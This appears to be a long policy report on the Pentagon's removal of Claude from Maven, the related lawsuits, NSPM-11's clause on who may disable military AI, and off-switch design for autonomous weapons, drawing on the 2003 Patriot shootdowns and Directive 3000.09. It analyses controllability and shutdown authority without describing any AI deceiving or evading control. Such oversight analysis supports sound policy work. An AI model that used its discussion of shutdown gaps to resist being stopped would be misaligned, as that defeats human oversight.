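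A more charitable reading is that the Pentagon judged the possible risk of keeping Claude to be smaller than the certain loss from dropping it in the first week of a war. That choice is reasonable, but it also means that a department with no substitute ready may leave a model running for months, even if it is convinced that the model is an "unacceptable national security threat," as Michael called it.

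It is less clear how much Claude did in the fighting. Maven used Claude, and by Stanley's estimate the replacement could not have started before the second half of April. If the 38 days of strikes that Stanley credited to Maven began with the war, Claude was probably in the platform for most of them. But the count of targets doesn't separate out the language model's share.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the software, and his figure covers more than Claude. Even if he exaggerates tenfold, a staff that lost its AI overnight would need 100 times as many working hours to produce the same plan.

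### What replaced Claude, and the cost

The Pentagon had to replace Claude on classified systems, including Maven, but not on GenAI.mil, because the talks about adding Claude to it had failed. In September Michael said that Maven and the rest of Palantir's work had switched "months ago." The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems on 8 June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Maven probably finished switching in June or July, four or five months after the order.

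Much of that time must have gone into agreements, security clearances and testing rather than software. The agreements with the eight suppliers for classified networks were not reached until nine weeks after Trump's post. A supplier's staff need security clearances, and Anthropic's own clearance for top-secret work had taken 18 months of vetting. Each model then has to pass tests in which evaluators give it realistic tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. In the meantime, commanders looked for suppliers themselves. By April, generals were calling small defense AI companies they had not dealt with before, as Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

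Sankar said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people who build applications on the platform choose among them. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so the Pentagon can keep its own copy and no supplier can withdraw it. This makes an open-weight model a more reliable fallback than a second hosted model, but also harder to recall.

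Michael and Sankar both described the change as painless. Sankar said it had no operational impact. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both men have a stake in the change being seen as painless, since Michael wrote the case for the label and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models as a feature. They may still be right. AI models improved quickly during those months, so users moving from an older Claude to a newer ChatGPT could well have noticed a gain regardless of which company made the newer model. But neither man offered figures on errors or delays during the change, which a commander would want before ordering another one.

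The cost of removing Claude is difficult to estimate. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement roughly indicates what the Pentagon was prepared to spend on one supplier, but not what it cost to leave. Testing, new contracts and retraining all take staff time that nobody bills as a removal cost. Contractors had to do the same work in their own products. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A large part of that loss would have come from Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company, a punishment that isn't needed to switch off a model.

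### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws. The federal trial court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the label under one law, along with the challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. The challenge to the label under the other, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, could go only to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. Because the challenges were split between two courts, both sides were able to win rulings.

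In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims in August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law behind the label is aimed at saboteurs and does not permit a ban on all business with a company.

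The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the label during the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Taken at face value, that reasoning would let a secretary label any AI company, because no supplier can fully explain or predict its model.

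On 25 September the panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials of both parties supported the request, among them Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that the label was a pretext, because Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before his department produced any formal justification. They also argued that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor. Clearinghouse reports that the case was still open in mid-November, without a settlement.

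None of this decides whether the Pentagon may stop using a model. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. If the full court sides with Anthropic, the company will lose the label and regain the right to compete for the work, but the Pentagon won't be required to put Claude back into Maven. The dispute also led to several proposals in Congress on military AI, which concern the rules for such tools more than whether the Pentagon uses Claude.

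### Whether the Pentagon still uses Claude

According to Michael and Sankar, Claude has been gone from Maven since the summer and from the other classified systems since about the end of September. Nobody has publicly contradicted them. The label that the appeals court upheld remains in force, so Claude is unlikely to return before the lawsuit ends.

The removal may not have been complete, however. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, began deploying Mythos around that time. If the reports were correct, the agency was installing an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was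 under orders to remove them. It is unclear whether the agency had stopped using Mythos by the fall.

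## The June 2026 memorandum on who may disable military AI

On 5 June, three months before Luna's interview, President Trump signed an order limiting suppliers' ability to switch off military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, without the government's approval, an AI system that troops depend on. The text does not name Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, saw "no other interpretation" than that it came from the dispute with that company, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

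### What the clause forbids

Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or enemy "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" such a system unless the government knows and approves.

Read literally, the word "capability" in the clause rules out most hosted models, because a supplier that runs the computers can switch off a model even if its contract forbids it. That includes OpenAI's models on the classified networks, where the company runs the protective software and can update it. Claude came much closer to complying, because Anthropic could not shut it down. The Pentagon was therefore replacing a model that its supplier couldn't disable with at least one that its supplier probably can. Agencies presumably read the word more loosely and accept a supplier's promise not to use the capability.

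The wording is also ambiguous, because the condition about government approval might apply only to modifying a system. In that case, no supplier could have the power to disable one even with permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* settles this in favor of the milder reading, that nobody may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval." The memorandum defines 11 terms but not "degrade," and a supplier degrades a model in some sense whenever it tightens a filter and the model starts refusing more requests. The memorandum also doesn't specify which systems troops "depend on." Maven surely qualifies, but a chatbot that drafts memos may not.

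The fear behind the clause has some basis outside the Anthropic case. Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) reports that Ukraine's drones were slowed that fall by restrictions on SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield satellite services. The case involves satellite links rather than AI, and a rule for American forces would not have helped Ukraine. It is also unclear who ordered the restrictions. The case supports the clause if SpaceX did, but if Washington did, it shows a government using a supplier's switch against an ally, which the clause would permit.

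### Termination and waivers

NSPM-11 gives orders to agencies, so it binds a company only through the company's contract. Nand Mulchandani, a former technology chief of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the effect "depends on the contract you write." Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, was waiting to see the contract clauses.

As far as the law allows, the secretary must end the Pentagon's contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, even where they are only subcontractors. The government can terminate a contract for convenience, which requires no fault and usually means paying for the work done so far. It can also terminate for default, which can leave the company owing the extra cost of a replacement. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year but must report each one to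 two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense interpreted the waiver as covering the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos.

This is a fairly weak deterrent to an abrupt shutdown. A supplier that switches off a model once, even at the worst possible moment, has not shown a repeated pattern. Ending its contract afterwards doesn't bring the model back, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. A supplier probably has more to fear from being labeled a supply-chain risk. The September ruling for the Pentagon widened the range of conduct that can lead to that label, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies.

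### Whether the government must have its own switch

The memorandum also requires agencies to adopt only AI designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed."

Shutting a system down, retraining the model and adding a filter would all count as corrective action. Shutdown is the most obvious of these, and an agency could hardly call a system controllable if nobody could stop it. But the definition sets no time limit and does not specify who must be able to act. A supplier that monitors the model and repairs it on request would satisfy the definition. The public text does not require the government to have its own off switch.

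The public memorandum defines one term close to this subject, "AI incident response," but never uses it. The term covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks. It may be left over from a draft, or it may matter in the classified annex that Trump also ordered. The definition covers only lost performance and lost or leaked data, so it would not apply to a model that skillfully does something nobody wanted.

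The White House was mainly afraid of losing access to its AI tools, while Luna was afraid of a tool that nobody could get rid of. The memorandum's opening paragraphs promise troops AI that will be available when it matters most, and a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict." *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate essays on the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thought the memorandum's standard meant in practice that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong." That would be a good rule, and it is close to Luna's, but it is his inference. The memorandum itself mentions severing only the supply chain, which the White House wants to prevent.

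### Where the clause and Luna's demand agree

The memorandum's clause bars some parties from being able to disable a military AI system, while Rep. Luna wants the Pentagon to be able to shut off its AI immediately. Whether the two conflict depends on where the shutoff control is located.

| Who can stop the system | The no-disable clause | Luna's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplier | Breached, unless the supplier needs approval | Unmet |
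| The supplier and the Pentagon | Breached, unless the supplier needs approval | Met |
| Only the Pentagon | Met | Met |
| Nobody | Met | Unmet |

An agency could easily end up in the last row by accident. It can remove the supplier's ability to disable a model, as the clause requires, without ever building its own way to do so. For example, it might copy a model to dozens of isolated sites without keeping a list of them.

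The Pentagon's administrators can already cut off users of a hosted model without asking the supplier, which is probably enough for an office chatbot. To stop agents, or the model itself, the Pentagon also needs control over the agents' permissions and either authority over the computers or a contract that requires their operator to obey a stop order immediately. Such a contract still depends on someone at the company responding to the order, so it doesn't fully meet Luna's demand.

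Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that the military has limited control over its AI because it largely rents it. Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. A promise from OpenAI not to disable ChatGPT would therefore not protect Maven unless Palantir made the same promise. (They also doubt that the Pentagon has fully replaced Claude, but the reports they link to about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March.) They want the government to rebuild enough expertise to develop and maintain key parts of its AI itself, above all the data systems, while still buying commercial technology. That would take years, but the Pentagon would not have to wait for it to add a switch on its own side of the connection.

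*Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues more specifically that the government should have the contractual and technical authority to stop any AI that a mission depends on, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep essential work going if the relationship with the supplier fails.

These powers differ a lot in what they require. To freeze a version, the Pentagon only needs to be able to refuse updates, though it then also keeps that version's faults. To go back to an earlier version, somebody must have stored its weights and the software that worked with them, and agents built for the newer model may fail on the older one. Continuing without the supplier is the hardest, because it requires a copy of the weights or a substitute model, enough computers, and people who know how to run them. But this ability,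 which the no-disable clause does not provide for, is what makes the first power usable.

### A dangerous fault at two in the morning

Suppose an engineer at a supplier discovers that a certain kind of input makes a deployed model send agents' instructions to the wrong units. If the supplier has no access to the model, as was the case with Anthropic, it can only warn the Pentagon, with or without the clause.

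A supplier that runs the model could stop it within minutes, but it needs approval from the "Federal Government." NSPM-11 does not name an office to give that approval or set a time limit for an answer. In federal procurement, normally only a contracting officer can change what a contract requires, and few contracting officers work at night. The officers monitoring the network are on duty overnight, and the unit using the model may be too. They know whether a mission is under way, but may have no authority to give approval on the government's behalf. If the supplier waits six hours, until 8 a.m., 1,000 agents that each take one action every 10 seconds will take 2.16 million actions.

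While it waits, the supplier may do anything that does not change the Pentagon's system. It can describe the dangerous input to all its contacts, save the logs, test a fix, and shut off the same model for its commercial customers. It is not allowed to stop inference for the Pentagon, and it is probably not allowed to make the model refuse the risky requests either, since that would degrade the system.

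The clause does not restrict the Pentagon's own staff, so the fastest lawful route is for the supplier to call someone on the government's side who can revoke the agents' permissions. That works only if the supplier and the Pentagon have agreed beforehand whom to call.

If the supplier stops the model anyway, doing so once could breach the contract but would not trigger the termination rule. A cautious company lawyer would tell the engineer to wait. Sometimes waiting would be right, because a supplier that can't see what military users are doing can't tell whether a convoy is relying on the model. This is the best argument for the clause, and it applies even to a supplier with good intentions.

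A contract could give approval in advance. For instance, it might let the supplier stop agents from sending or changing anything for 30 minutes if the duty officer does not answer within five minutes. The Pentagon would object that the supplier then decides what counts as an emergency, which is the sort of discretion it refused to leave to Anthropic. The Pentagon could limit the permission to office systems, excluding targeting and air defense. Approval might also come from outside the Pentagon. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order from Homeland Security would presumably count, since the memorandum requires approval from the federal government, not from the department using the system.

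### Who sets the limits

Nguyen thought the clause had settled who controls a deployed system, one of the two questions in the Anthropic dispute. He thought the other question, what the system may lawfully do, was still open, as was whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides it. He wanted Congress to write the main parts of the memorandum into law. But the clause may not fully settle the first question, because it excludes the supplier but leaves open whether the operator, the commander or the secretary has the power to shut the system off.

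Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden administration's policies on military AI, found more continuity than change in the memorandum. But a policy that makes commanders accountable works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their own power, and he questioned whether anyone trusted this White House to do so. An off switch has the same weakness, because an official who approves of what the system is doing won't use it.

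The privacy organization EPIC objected to what the memorandum, NSPM-11, removed. The Biden-era memorandum it replaced had an accompanying framework that prohibited some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has no such framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC also criticized the new memorandum for mentioning the privacy and civil liberties only of "American citizens," when noncitizens in the country have rights too. The loss of the framework matters for shutdowns, though EPIC did not discuss them, because a list of prohibited uses gives an officer a reason to stop a system before it malfunctions. The old policy also required inventories of AI, according to *Harden It or Ship It?* by the law firm Ward & Berry, and administrators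 need an inventory to find everything they have to switch off.

Some advocacy groups were hostile, but Rocco explained in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the updated policies and the recruitment of technical experts.

### Contract terms since June

Contractors' lawyers at Crowell & Moring predicted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the policy's principles would become contract requirements. Ward & Berry, which also represents contractors, expected these to be familiar security rules, such as change control, which requires authorized approval before anyone alters a system. That would suit the clause, because change-control procedures usually include a faster process for emergencies.

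Ward & Berry also thought the clause was hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone may modify. This problem seems smaller than they suggest, because changes to a public copy don't affect the Pentagon's copy. The Pentagon mainly has to check that the file it installs is the one it tested.

The terms published so far have dealt with matters other than who may disable a model. In January, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. That language limits a supplier's say over what a model does, but not its technical power to turn the model off. On 20 October, the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, issued templates for buying language models to implement Trump's rules against ideological bias. Harper's (2026) account of the templates, *Pentagon issues guidance on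 AI procurements*, does not mention disabling a system.

The General Services Administration's new AI clause, effective 19 October, is mainly about protecting government data. It overrides conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Three days is reasonable for a breach of data rules but useless for a fault that needs an immediate response. The spring draft, at least, also let the government suspend its use of a system that broke the rules, as Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* explained, but the agency would still need the technical means to do so.

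More specific rules may exist out of public view. NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September for the classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a deadline of 3 October for new purchasing procedures and testing methods. None appears to be public. The eight agreements for classified networks may or may not already contain a no-disable clause or an emergency contact. If the Pentagon wrote any of them as an "other transaction," a flexible agreement outside the usual purchasing rules, its limits and dispute procedure are largely whatever the two sides negotiated, as Lawfare pointed out.

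## Automated weapons: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Pentagon's rules

A weapon can leave far less time for a stop order than a chatbot or an agent does. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart, killing all three people aboard, although the crews had the means to hold fire both times.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control van and several missile launchers, and it defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software tracks each object the radar detects and classifies it by features such as speed, height and course. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must give the command to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself at anything that meets its criteria unless someone stops it. The software of 2003 followed rules written by engineers and had little in common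 with today's AI models. But in automatic mode, Patriot fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

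The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a relay through a neighboring battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

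A person decided whether to fire, so the soldiers could have stopped the weapon by not firing. But they had been trained to react quickly to generic threats, not to recognize false alarms, and they believed the missile was about to hit them. To stop them, a commander elsewhere who knew about the Tornado would have had to notice the mistake and get an order through the relay within the same minute.

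### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

The loss of the Tornado made coalition pilots and air defense crews nervous. Within about two days, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile after his instruments indicated that a radar had locked on to him. The target turned out to be a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt.

As a precaution, Patriot crews also kept their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone switched the launchers to ready. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes this in his book *Army of None* (2018), for which he interviewed the Army psychologist John Hawley.

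On 2 April a Patriot battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile. The battalion's headquarters ordered the launchers readied as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles killed Nathan White, a Navy lieutenant flying an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. US Central Command's inquiry found that the system had mistaken White's jet for a ballistic missile. Scharre writes that the track was entirely false and that interference between Patriot radars placed close together had probably produced it.

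The precaution failed because whether Patriot fired depended on two settings, and the order to the launchers changed only one of them.

| Software mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires when the crew gives the command |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires by itself when a track meets its criteria |

While the launchers were on standby, the two modes had the same result, so a crew could forget which one they were in. Standby worked as an off switch for ten days. Then someone lifted it for a sensible reason, and the weapon came back on in a more dangerous state than headquarters expected. Switching the software to semi-automatic first would probably have saved White, but it would have delayed the response by a few seconds if the missile had been real. A short-range ballistic missile falls at more than a kilometer a second, so one that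 the radar detects 60 kilometers away arrives in less than a minute.

### Why the crews trusted the screen

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review of the war by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for. But in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

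Those numbers make even rare mistakes dangerous. Suppose each sortie passed a Patriot radar once and the software mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. It would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. In a war with hundreds of enemy missiles and few friendly flights, the same software's alarms would have been much more trustworthy.

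Hawley had worked on Patriot for decades at the Army Research Laboratory. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed developers who automated tasks without considering what was left for the crew to do, and an Army that trained soldiers in routine drills rather than in judging when the system was wrong. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then overruling the system in seconds. He wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew becomes a "de facto fully automated system." The most important lesson for Luna's demand seems to be that a shutoff control adds little safety if its operators have no reason to use it in time. A second control for a more senior officer would not have helped either crew much.

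Even clear orders to stop firing can differ in what they stop. For American air-defense crews, "cease fire" ends new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to keep those missiles from hitting anything, if the equipment allows it. Once the missiles were on their way to White, "cease fire" would not have stopped them.

Switching the batteries off would have prevented both shootdowns but left troops and bases exposed to the nine ballistic missiles. The practical fallback from automatic mode was semi-automatic mode, which requires a skilled crew. A person fired the missile that hit the Tornado, so having a person fire the weapon isn't enough to prevent a mistaken shootdown.

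### The "governable" principle and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had adopted a version of Luna's demand six years before she made it. In February 2020 the secretary of defense approved five ethical principles requiring that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To make AI governable, the department must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." Disengaging can mean breaking off an attack while the system stays on, and deactivating means switching off the system or one of its functions.

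The principle sets no time limit and does not specify who must be able to act. Unintended behavior is also a narrower trigger than Luna's "if needed," because a commander might have to stop a weapon that is working as designed, for instance when a ceasefire begins. Somebody also has to recognize the behavior as unintended, which neither Patriot crew did until it was too late.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on the subject and gives more detailed rules. It applies the five principles to weapons that use AI and adds requirements for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they use AI. (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) Three of its requirements directly concern stopping a weapon.

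1. Ending engagements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

2. Operator controls. The controls must show trained operators clearly which actions are theirs and which are the system's. They must report the system's status and provide "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating its functions.

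3. Testing. The hardware and software must pass realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, including a search for behavior that nobody anticipated. After an update, testers must check that critical safety features still work. For weapons that need senior approval, tests before fielding must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

The first requirement would have made little difference in 2003, because both shots fell within the area and time the batteries were meant to defend. The second is much more relevant to what happened on 2 April, because a display that made the automatic mode obvious might have led someone to change it before the launchers went to ready. The third might have revealed the interference if testers had placed several Patriot radars as close together as the Army did in Iraq.

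The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon never defines "appropriate," and considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons. The wording is vague for a practical reason, since a ship under missile attack allows less time for judgment than a drone hunting for tanks. But the vagueness also makes the rule hard to break, because an official could argue that one minute of attention from a tired crew was appropriate in the circumstances.

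The directive defines a category of operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." It also allows other autonomous weapons that meet the design and testing rules, even if their operators cannot stop them after launch.

### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon, so a weapon without an off switch should fail their review.

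Many of the weapons the military is most likely to use are exempt from this review, however. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised ones that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot's job against ballistic missiles fits the second exemption. The argument for that exemption is that these defenses are decades old, aim at missiles and drones rather than people, and can't wait for a human decision on each target. But a weapon of this kind killed White, and the exemption would also cover a base's new defenses against drone swarms.

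The deputy secretary may also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so the requirements for controls and testing still formally apply, but that matters less if no senior reviewer checks whether the program has met them.

In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet required the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Developers may have been avoiding fully autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything they built. More recent information is scarce. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

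The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed drones and any system that isn't a weapon, so it probably doesn't cover an AI program that recommends targets to a person. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that this is a mistake. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and sends out drones could soon select and engage targets as the directive defines those terms, and the paper says the Pentagon should treat it as a weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers a more modest update.

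The CSIS proposal would help with shutdowns. If one program directs 500 drones, the most useful off switch may be in that program, but under the current rules reviewers could examine the controls of each drone type without examining the program's. The proposal would not cover every deadly error, though. In the first days of the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The target looked valid, so nobody would have thought to switch anything off.

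### A drone that has lost its radio link

A drone can't receive an order to stop if its radio link fails, which can happen when an enemy jams it, a hill blocks it or the drone flies out of range. For most of today's drones, losing the link stops the attack, but not safely. According to CSIS, they fall out of the sky or drift off course because they depend on a human operator for flying, navigation and the decision to strike.

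Armies therefore have a strong reason to build drones that can keep operating on their own, but nobody can recall such drones. The CSIS paper found that no country had yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and described Russia's V2U as the closest. Narrower functions, such as recognizing a target automatically, were already routine in Ukraine.

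Under the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact could not start attacking targets that no authorized person had selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, but a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails now counts as having an autonomous mode, so it normally needs the senior review. Under the general rule on ending attacks, a drone that reaches its limits must either stop or request operator input, so one that has lost contact must stop.

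If a drone loses its link, safety depends on the limits somebody set before launch. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley, the link fails five minutes later, and a column of friendly tanks then enters the valley. The commander knows the column is there but can't call off the drone. Several kinds of limit can reduce this danger.

A time limit is the most dependable because a clock works under jamming. It also limits how far the drone can fly. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone with ten minutes left can reach any point within about 17 kilometers, an area of roughly 870 square kilometers. Cutting the time to five minutes reduces the area to a quarter, about 220 square kilometers. In the valley, a short enough limit would end the attack before the friendly column arrived.

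An area limit can be much tighter. A box two kilometers on each side covers only four square kilometers, however long the drone stays up. But the drone has to track its position, and an enemy who jams its radio link may well jam satellite navigation too. The drone can then estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the error grows as it flies. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, the drone could be 400 meters outside the box after flying 20 kilometers.

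A limit on targets restricts the drone to one kind of object, such as tanks or active radars. This protects a school bus fairly well but does little to protect the friendly column, since both armies may have similar tanks. The drone could query the tanks electronically, as the Patriot crew queried the Tornado, and likewise misclassify them as hostile when they don't reply. Finally, the number of weapons on board limits how many wrong targets a drone can attack. A drone that destroys itself in its attack can hit only one, but a hundred may be launched together.

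The designer must also decide what the drone does when it reaches the limit. It can fly home, land, circle until contact returns or destroy itself. Flying home brings an armed drone that may be faulty back over its own troops. Circling uses up the battery and only postpones the choice. Self-destruction can't be undone and requires an empty area.

If a drone must stop after a short time without contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming it, as with a field device whose permission to operate expires. If the drone carries on alone, the commander effectively decides before launch when it will stop, and can't stop it sooner if circumstances change. If Luna meant that someone must be able to turn off every system immediately, the Pentagon could not use weapons that continue attacking without a link. More likely, she hadn't considered such weapons.

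### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, nine days before Luna's interview.

No updated directive appears to be public. On 13 August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023, with no changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, as agencies often do, or circulated a new version internally. Unless it has issued a new version, the 2023 text remains in force, including its deactivation requirements.

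Those requirements would probably survive a revision. NSPM-11 requires the update to be consistent with the memorandum's policy that AI be controllable, and deleting the procedures for switching off a weapon would be hard to reconcile with that policy. The requirements also cost little compared with testing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions to use force into law.

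Testing and the senior review are more vulnerable to revision, because they take time and the memorandum aims to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." A revision could keep the wording on deactivation and still weaken that safeguard by giving testers fewer chances to find out when deactivation fails.

### Gallego's objections

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, "allow for termination" and resist enemy manipulation. He doubted that 90 days was enough to analyze the effects of changing it, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

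His most original point concerned allies that host US forces, which might withdraw permission for bases or overflights if an American autonomous weapon killed people in their country. An enemy who knew this could trick a hastily built weapon into such an incident. An off switch offers limited protection against this because the enemy needs only one error and would try to cause it before anyone noticed, so testing the weapon against deception helps more.

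Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from software that only recommends targets, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office buying many of these weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He did not ask who could shut the weapons off or how fast. He told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back, and no reply appears to be public.

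A Pentagon official told NOTUS in general terms that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. The directive doesn't use that phrase, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human action after activation. The official may have been describing current practice, or counting the person who activates the weapon as the human in the loop. Either way, the phrase is a poor guarantee, because a human was in the loop when Patriot shot down the Tornado.

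### The case for speed

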